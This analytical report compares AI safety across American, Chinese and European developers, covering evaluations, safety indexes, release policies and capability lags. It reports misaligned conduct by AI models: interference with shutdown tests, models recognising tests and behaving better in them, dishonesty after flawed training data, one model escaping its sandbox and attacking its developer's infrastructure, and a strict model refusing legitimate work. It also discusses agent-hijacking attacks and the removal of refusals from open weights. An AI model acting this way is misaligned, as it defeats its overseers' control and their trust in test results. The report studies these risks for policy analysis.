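A study from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, found that models could become dishonest in areas unrelated to their additional training data when as little as 1 to 5% of that data was flawed (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Any developer that trains on imperfect data could have this problem, whatever its government requires.

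The laboratory's choice of models is also useful, because it includes closed Chinese models and an open American one.

| | Open-weight | Closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 6 | 2 |
| American | 1 | 4 |

This design can in principle separate the effect of country from that of open release, but the only open American model was Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about 1,000 billion. A difference in their results could come from size alone.

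Liu and colleagues' main findings are about types of model and training more than countries. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were much more persuasive than earlier models. Safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against picking up unsafe habits from their own experience. Special training worked better against manipulation, reducing the shift in a model's opinions by up to 62%.

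### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and explains that a model may try to look less dangerous in either kind of test. The problem is especially serious for shutdown tests because their scenarios are often artificial.

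Suppose two models each interfere with shutdown 5% of the time when they recognise a test and 30% of the time otherwise, including in real use. If the first recognises 80% of tests and the second 20%, the first will interfere in 10% of tests and the second in 25%. The first will look much safer only because it recognises more tests.

Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave several models a test that threatens their goals or continued operation. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80% for recognising the test, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1. Chinese models had scored near zero a few months earlier. If their behaviour in tests has improved recently, part of the reason could be that they recognise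 tests more often.

Other measurements give a different order. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found that Kimi K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5. LatchBio counted signs that a model was thinking about how its answer would be graded, which is different from suspecting a safety test. Neither American nor Chinese models are consistently better at recognising tests, so applying a single correction to each country's scores would not work.

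It is also unclear whether the tests overstate or understate how often models misbehave. Concordia found that DeepSeek's model often recognised the shutdown test but still interfered in 40% of cases without guardrails. In real use, it might interfere more often if recognising the test had improved its behaviour, or less often if it had treated the test as a puzzle with nothing at stake. Fangcun had the same problem and warned that its results may not fully reflect normal use.

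### The testers' interests

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, so it might choose comparisons that favour American companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the 2025 results by claiming that "American AI dominates". The GLM-5.2 assessment is more credible because it also reports results that help a Chinese company, including that the public hijacking attacks all failed.

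CAISI's later work adds little on safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers what the model can do and finds it well behind American rivals. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre now has a new name, CAISSI, and no permanent director, and its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Withholding bad results for American models would also bias the comparison.

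DeepSeek paid for Concordia's assessment, and Concordia may want more work from Chinese developers. But the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia published some unflattering results, including the 40% rate of interference with shutdown. Fangcun found a similar rate without receiving money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek's funding distorted Concordia's result.

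The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CrowdStrike's finding that a mention of Tibet was associated with less secure code may be an example. Hidden differences justify better tests, but they aren't evidence that Chinese models are less safe in general. American models can have hidden faults too, as SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

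### What open weights do to a safeguard

CAISI describes its misuse results as a lower bound, because people who download a model can remove its refusals. So although GLM-5.2 refuses dangerous requests more often than other Chinese models, its refusals may stop a casual user but not a determined and skilled one.

Open release weakens some protections more than others. Criminals want to remove a model's refusals, but a business that runs an agent wants the agent to keep resisting hijacking and shutting down when told, and can add protections of its own. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is therefore more likely to last after release than its refusals.

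Weak refusals are more dangerous in a model that is good at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the cyber tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute, which did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack on a simulated company network cost about $42, and the model did as well on that test as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. Weak refusals had mattered less in Kimi K3, which was a weaker hacker. In July it scored 32.2% on hacking tests, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

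*China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, such as the permissions an agent receives and the sandbox it runs in. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has an interest in this argument, but Concordia's results support part of it. Guardrails made DeepSeek's model much safer, though only for people who chose to use them. Hall also quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that American restrictions can stop capable models from spreading.

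Closed models create a different problem for testers, because the developer can change them at any time. SecureBio regularly puts the same 542 biology prompts to models from ten developers, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most results stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November. However, one Anthropic model's rate of answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%. A test of a closed model can therefore be out of date within a month, a problem testers avoid with downloaded weights because those stay fixed. The initial 37% rate also shows that a strict model can turn away a lot of legitimate work.

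### Which differences survive

Political honesty is the difference most clearly linked to a system of control. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI is a US agency and decided what counted as misleading, but Pan and Xu found a similar pattern in academic research. Missing provider-side safeguards are unlikely to explain the difference, since there is no obvious reason why removing a safety filter would make a model repeat propaganda. Chinese law, which requires political control, is a plausible cause.

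Someone seeking dangerous help with biology can get more of it from the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested than from the American services. It is much less certain that this difference between the products would remain if they had the same safeguards. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, can resist known attacks on agents, so the twelvefold gap in agent security from 2025 no longer describes Chinese models in general well. The evidence doesn't support a national ranking on loss of control or on honesty outside politics.

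Europe is largely missing from these comparisons. None of CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, Concordia's DeepSeek assessment and the Shanghai laboratory's list includes Mistral. Testing one of Mistral's open-weight models beside Chinese and American open-weight models of similar capability would remove the largest confounder, which is how the models are released. But it would test only one European company, and a good result could be due to Mistral's own practices as easily as to the AI Act.

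## Company safety practices and how far the country explains them

Mistral is missing from the main tests of Chinese and American models, but the best-known comparison of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), includes it. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

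| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
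| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The "current harms" domain covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military work. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company earned more than a D+. The three leaders are American, but the three companies that failed come from the United States, China and Europe. The four highest-ranked companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

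### Averages by country

The five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral has 0.33. The American and Chinese averages differ by 1.04, but two American companies, Anthropic and xAI, differ by 2.01, almost twice as much.

The national gap would still be fairly unusual if the national labels were assigned at random. Of the 56 possible groups of three from the eight American and Chinese companies, only three have an average score as low as the actual Chinese group's. But the Chinese companies share more than a government, so this calculation can't show that the government caused their low scores.

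Recent changes in ranking also point to differences between companies. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. They moved in opposite directions even though both faced the same new law, California's SB 53, which came into force between the two editions.

One European company can't show how European developers behave on average or how much they differ. If the institute had graded only xAI from the United States, the American score would have been 0.65, below the Chinese average. The institute chooses companies mainly for the strength of their models, but it requires at least one from each of three continents. Mistral may have been included because of that rule. If so, the index compares a mid-ranking European developer with America's best.

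The gap between the two larger groups depends heavily on the domain. The averages below convert the letter grades back into numbers, so they are approximate.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
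| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, the domain that depends most on what products do and least on what companies write. Scores in that domain also reflect more than how models behave. Companies get credit for watermarks, and Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content. Military work counts too, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic for it. Still, most of the American lead comes from domains where the evidence is largely documents, and a company can score badly there because it does little or because it publishes little.

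### Regulation and disclosure in the grades

In its advice to each of the three Chinese companies, the index says the company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". The institute had given its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American habits of voluntary publication. This is fairer to the companies, but it means that a Chinese company's grade partly reflects its government's regulation.

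Shared rules can't explain why Z.ai scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek. The index describes deferring entirely to the government on extreme risks as "complete passivity". This criticism is understandable, because a Chinese company that did only what the launch assessment required would have no reason to plan for loss of control.

Mistral's last place, which the institute calls "European dissonance", may not mean that European law has failed. The AI Office could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The strictest duties also cover only models above the computing threshold or ones the Commission designates. The Code of Practice mainly concerns what a company tells the AI Office, and that information may never reach the public or the index.

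The law also covers companies based outside Europe, so a company's headquarters is a poor guide to the laws it faces. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the same code as Mistral, yet the four companies' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66. The index offers a simpler explanation for Mistral's grade, which is that its leadership "consistently downplays" the risks of frontier AI.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering gave the reviewers more to credit. Any benefit from answering can't always be large, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which did not. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised in October 2025.

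The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The index also reflects the institute's concern with extreme risk, since existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall score. But the American lead in that domain is smaller than in most others, so removing it would slightly widen the overall national gap.

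The reviewers' judgement matters more. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they disagreed, and small differences between companies' grades mean very little.

### Chinese safety results that the public can see

The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

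The companies may have run the tests without publishing the results. Public chatbots in China have to pass the launch assessment, and the results go to the regulator. Companies also take part in CAICT's testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* attributes their participation partly to the institute's work with an industry alliance. However, CAICT mostly publishes scores without names. The count shows that customers choosing a Chinese model can rarely look up how it performed. For 22 of the 31 models with results, customers had to wait until after launch to see them.

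There appears to be no comparable count of American releases. The closest source is the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which records what each company has published about tests of abilities such as hacking. It is organized by company, so it can't provide a percentage of releases.

An American percentage would also need careful interpretation. Suppose a company publishes full safety reports for its two flagship models and nothing for 18 small ones. Its rate is 10%, although it has reported on every model near the frontier. A fair comparison would count only flagship models and only results available at launch. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so a high American figure for 2026 would partly reflect that law.

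### DeepSeek's rules for open weights

In July the institute advised DeepSeek to publish a safety framework. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". The policy will probably raise the company's score in the next index whether or not it changes any model.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approvals for offering a model on DeepSeek's own servers and for publishing its weights. Before it publishes weights, DeepSeek will test the model without its server-side filters.

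DeepSeek compares a model with existing models in each of four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The result determines which of the policy's three tiers the model falls into.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
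| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", protective measures, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

One area is enough to put a model in the top tier, L3. A model that lags in chemistry but hacks as well as the best closed model is L3, and by default DeepSeek won't publish its weights. The company could still offer the model through its website. If the remaining risk is too high, it can also postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability.

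DeepSeek's policy separates the staff who evaluate safety from those who manage releases. The committee is less independent, because some of its members presumably want the product to ship. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams that include management and product as well as security and law, and that it invites outside experts when necessary.

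DeepSeek promises that each future model will come with a statement of the risks the company evaluated and its reasons for publishing the model. But the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and the company hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. If it releases an L3 model, outsiders may have to trust that the margin was large enough.

### Possible causes of the policy

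DeepSeek's list of risks is almost the same as the EU code's, which adds only radiological and nuclear weapons. "Systemic risk" is also the AI Act's term. Even the comparison with open-weight models has a European parallel. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which is based on the code, requires some protections for a model's weights only if the model is at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market.

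The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months before DeepSeek published its policy. European law is therefore a plausible cause, but the vocabulary could have come from elsewhere, because companies and researchers in several countries now use similar lists. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese organisations. The EU's code also calls for companies to set out acceptable levels of risk in advance, and a policy based on expert judgement might not meet that requirement.

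DeepSeek's committee looks more like a product of Chinese rules than its three tiers do. China's trial measures on ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members, the same minimum as DeepSeek's. The measures explain the committee's form better than they explain the policy's date, which was three years later, and they contain nothing like the three tiers.

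The timing fits TC260's Framework 3.0 better. In September it listed removable safeguards as a weakness of open models, and DeepSeek's tests without filters address that weakness. The framework isn't binding, though, and companies sometimes help write the documents they later follow. CSET's translation of the 2024 content standard lists both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as drafters.

There is less sign of pressure from customers, who were using DeepSeek's models in record numbers despite its failing grade. Investors are another possible source of pressure. A headline of 19 November, listed with Liu's article on the policy, was a question about whether DeepSeek had completed a funding round of around 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), and it gave the number of investors as 31. New investors might well ask about catastrophic risks, but there is no evidence that these investors did.

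The remaining explanation is the influence of other companies. Liu discusses the policy alongside Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI's account of its safety measures on 18 November, and Amodei's proposal on 30 November for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei's proposal came only three days before DeepSeek's document, too late to have prompted a new committee and 12 pages of procedure. Earlier decisions by Chinese rivals are more likely influences.

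### Other Chinese companies that held something back

On 24 October the Beijing company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). It offered the model through its own service first and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot also described how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls this account frank and unusual for a product launch, but points out that outsiders could not check the company's figures until the weights were available.

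In the British tests, the same model did not refuse any cyber task and matched Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, which casts doubt on how much the reduction achieved. The original version may have been even more dangerous, so the reduction could have been real but too small.

Alibaba released its flagship Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights, which Stan (2026) describes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* as a departure from earlier Qwen flagships. But Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private, and it charges for access to the new model. Selling access gives a company a reason to keep weights private even if it sees no danger in publishing them, so this release is only weak evidence of caution.

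MiniMax gave a clearer safety reason for restricting its M4 model. In tests, the model broke published encryption schemes, escaped from its sandbox and attacked the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will provide them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. This resembles Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos to selected users. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times and presents such measures as proof of Chinese responsibility, but MiniMax had little reason to invent an attack on its own infrastructure.

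All four companies acted within about seven weeks, though no known Chinese law required it. They may have copied one another, received the same informal advice from officials, or noticed the same jump in hacking ability. If they were copying one another, developers with no European business would probably publish similar tiers soon. If European law were the main cause, those developers would have little reason to do so, and DeepSeek would probably start adding the measurable risk levels that its policy lacks.

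### Age, openness and other confounders

The three companies that failed the index were all founded in 2023. They average 0.48, compared with 1.67 for the six older companies, and every older company scored higher than all three. The 1.19 gap is larger than the gap between the United States and China. Age is a plausible cause, because safety teams, whistleblowing procedures and outside testing take time to build. But a trait found by searching nine companies for something the failing ones share could be a coincidence, so the pattern needs to be tested on other companies.

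Comparing companies of the same age allows a rough comparison between systems of control. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, are equally old and both known for open-weight models. Their scores differ by only 0.14. xAI, an American company of the same age, scores 0.18 higher than DeepSeek. The country makes little visible difference among these three, although they all score so low that there is little room for a difference.

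Open release is harder to separate from nationality. All four companies outside the United States built their reputations on open-weight models, but only Meta did among the five American ones. One of the index's indicators also covers preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which a developer can hardly do once it has published the weights. So part of the national gap could come from the difference between open and closed developers.

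But a company's country doesn't determine how open its models are. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish the weights of some flagships, while Alibaba has recently moved the other way. Chinese policy also encourages openness, so a researcher who fully controlled for openness would remove some of the state's influence from the comparison.

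Wealth explains less of the difference in scores than one might expect. Alibaba is far larger than Z.ai but scored almost the same, while Google DeepMind and Meta, both very well funded, scored 0.69 apart. Money still matters for some indicators, such as controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, which few small companies can afford.

Access to chips could affect a company's safety testing in two ways. Tests use the same chips as training, so a company that is short of chips has to give up more training to run them. A shortage can also keep a company's models behind the frontier, which gives it less reason to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities that the models probably lack. In that case, a low risk-assessment score would partly reflect less dangerous models.

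Founders' beliefs vary within countries as well as between them. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, and treats openness as part of its mission. According to the headline about DeepSeek's funding, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, remained in control. A founder with control can keep to a belief that investors or customers dislike.

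### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Studying one company under two legal systems would hold its founders, money and chips constant. A later version of METR's framework combines the EU's code with SB 53 and identifies material that comes from the Californian law. A researcher could do the same with a real company's framework, then check which practices the company adopted only after a law required them. But companies prefer a single procedure for every market. If Anthropic applied a European rule worldwide, comparing its European and American products would show no difference, even though the law had worked.

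Chinese open-weight models avoid this problem for one part of the question. The same weights can run on the developer's service in China and on a foreign cloud service. If the two services respond differently to the same dangerous requests, the difference must come from the filters and instructions around the model, not its training. This would help show what the developer adds under Chinese law, though the foreign service would have its own rules and practices.

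Alibaba has published the weights of some models and kept others closed under the same government and management, so comparing them could help show how open release affects safety practices. If the closed models came with more testing and stronger refusals, the form of release would be a likely cause. A researcher would have to compare models of similar age and ability, because Alibaba may test its strongest models more thoroughly whether or not it publishes their weights.

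When a new law takes effect, researchers can compare the companies it covers with those it doesn't. Suppose that companies selling in Europe publish safety results for 40% of their flagship models before a law and 70% after it, while companies that don't sell there go from 20% to 35%. The first group improved by 15 percentage points more than the second, and this difference is the estimated effect of the law. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the law and the second group doesn't copy the first. DeepSeek's policy suggests that copying is common enough to make the estimate too low.

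## Capability and speed under the three pressures

DeepSeek's release rules depend on how far its models lag behind the best closed ones. Estimates of the capability lag for Chinese models in 2026 range from about one to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring the lag.

### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Zhipu had ranked its model much nearer the frontier, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

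CAISI's estimate uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It set the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If GLM-5.2 solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it 91% of the time.

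The method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task. GLM-5.2's scores don't fit that assumption well.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
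| Public software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Private software test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The maths scores are close partly because the problems are now too easy to show differences between strong models. The scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI used one that Zhipu supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The two software tests differ more. On SWE-Bench Verified, which anyone can download, GPT-5.5's odds of passing a check were about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, they were about five times GLM-5.2's. Developers may have trained on the public test, deliberately or because its answers are online, whereas CAISI keeps PortBench private. PortBench may also test a harder kind of work. Either way, a business with its own unpublished code should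 probably give the PortBench result more weight.

### Different lags for the same models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index by a method similar to CAISI's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis chooses its own weights and gives 58% to agents and short coding tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on both scales when the model came out in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

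| Estimate | Chinese models covered | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, overall | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

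Kimi K3 is strongest in the agent and coding work that Artificial Analysis weights most heavily. It still scored below a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a mathematics test much harder than the school competitions. scaling01 made its own preliminary calculation of Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index from the few results then available.

These lags measure how long ago an American model first reached the same level. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to match the best American model, and it can be much longer. On scaling01's trend line, they would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. They can catch up faster on a single skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did when it matched Mythos 5 in hacking.

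The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The two averages are consistent only if the frontier was advancing at about 24 points a year, so each month of lag now means a larger gap in ability than before.

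China's position looks strongest when its gap with the US is measured in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6% in June, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October.

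Earlier editions of the Stanford index calculated their percentage from scores on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage without changing any votes. If the 2026 figure has the same source and the leaders score around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small difference in how much people like the answers, and it is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a week of programming.

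Chinese developers were probably four to eight months behind on broad measures by mid-2026 and closer in coding and agent tasks. The gap may have stopped shrinking since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months.

### Chips and money

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If the restrictions work, Chinese developers should train with less computing power and produce weaker models. Epoch AI's data on models from 2025 supports both predictions.

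| Model | Country | Weights | Estimated training operations | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | Open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | US | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

OpenAI used roughly 14 times as much computing for GPT-5 as Alibaba did for Qwen3, and GPT-5 scored about 5 points higher. But when OpenAI trained an open-weight model with nearly the same amount of computing as Alibaba, the model scored almost 6 points lower than Alibaba's. That makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers lag because they waste the computing they have. It doesn't show that Alibaba's engineers are better, because OpenAI had little reason to give away its best methods. Grok 4 shows that computing isn't enough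 on its own, although Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

Chinese developers' shortage of computing power could be due to a lack of money rather than export controls. According to Caixin Global's summary of the 2026 index, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion. The previous edition, covering 2024, put private investment at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. But these figures exclude much of China's state funding, and money is no longer scarce for some Chinese developers. CAISI notes that Zhipu's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company had never lacked money and that its problem was the chip embargo.

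There is good evidence of a computing shortage, and the export controls probably cause much of it. Nobody has measured how many months they add to the lag. Some banned chips still reach China, and CNAS lists access to them among the ways China keeps up. The Chinese government's pressure to use domestic chips may delay developers further.

### Copying, talent and state control

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can ask a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according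 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The Decoder considers Kimi K3's uneven abilities consistent with that accusation. In joint tests, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. American services block many hacking requests, so a developer copying their models' answers would collect fewer good ones on hacking than on ordinary programming. But Moonshot may also have concentrated on the coding tests that customers look at.

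scaling01 found that Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, which could mark the start of large-scale copying. Following a known path is also easier than finding one, and the comparison featured the two fastest Chinese developers. Copying helps to explain why the lag is short. It can't explain why there is a lag at all. A better test will come if American companies manage to block it, because Chinese progress should then slow even where the supply of chips hasn't changed.

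A general shortage of researchers is a weak explanation. According to the Stanford index, China produced 41% of top AI papers and, in the latest count, 30 notable models compared with 50 from the United States. A few hundred people with experience of very large training runs could still matter more than thousands of papers, but there is no good count of such people.

There is no comparable measurement for state control either. Political training may damage some answers, and the approval procedure takes staff and time, but Alibaba's result with limited computing suggests that neither greatly reduces capability in general. Differences between developers within each country also suggest this. scaling01 found that Google was already behind the leading Chinese developers on Artificial Analysis' index, although it has plenty of chips and is under the same government as OpenAI and Anthropic.

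### Why Europe is further behind

Epoch AI's data includes a European model, Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025 with a score of 134.9. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that score in September 2024, so Mistral was almost eight months behind the American frontier. Mistral Medium 3 also scored about 4 points below DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The uncertainty is wide, and Mistral has released newer models since. For 2024, Stanford counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

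The clearest figures are for capital. Mario Draghi's report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), put the EU's share of global venture capital fundraising at 5%, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China. In 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its largest round, while OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round.

Draghi also found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, but this raises the cost of training by much less. The 10²⁶-operation run that would cost about $140 million in chip rental needs roughly 97 million kilowatt-hours, if each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts. Paying 20 cents instead of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $12 million, or 8%. A long wait for a grid connection could do more damage, since it delays the whole data centre.

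Market size is harder to assess. The EU has about 450 million people, more than the United States, but a startup has to deal with many languages and national legal systems to reach them. Draghi's report cites this fragmentation as a major reason young companies leave for the United States.

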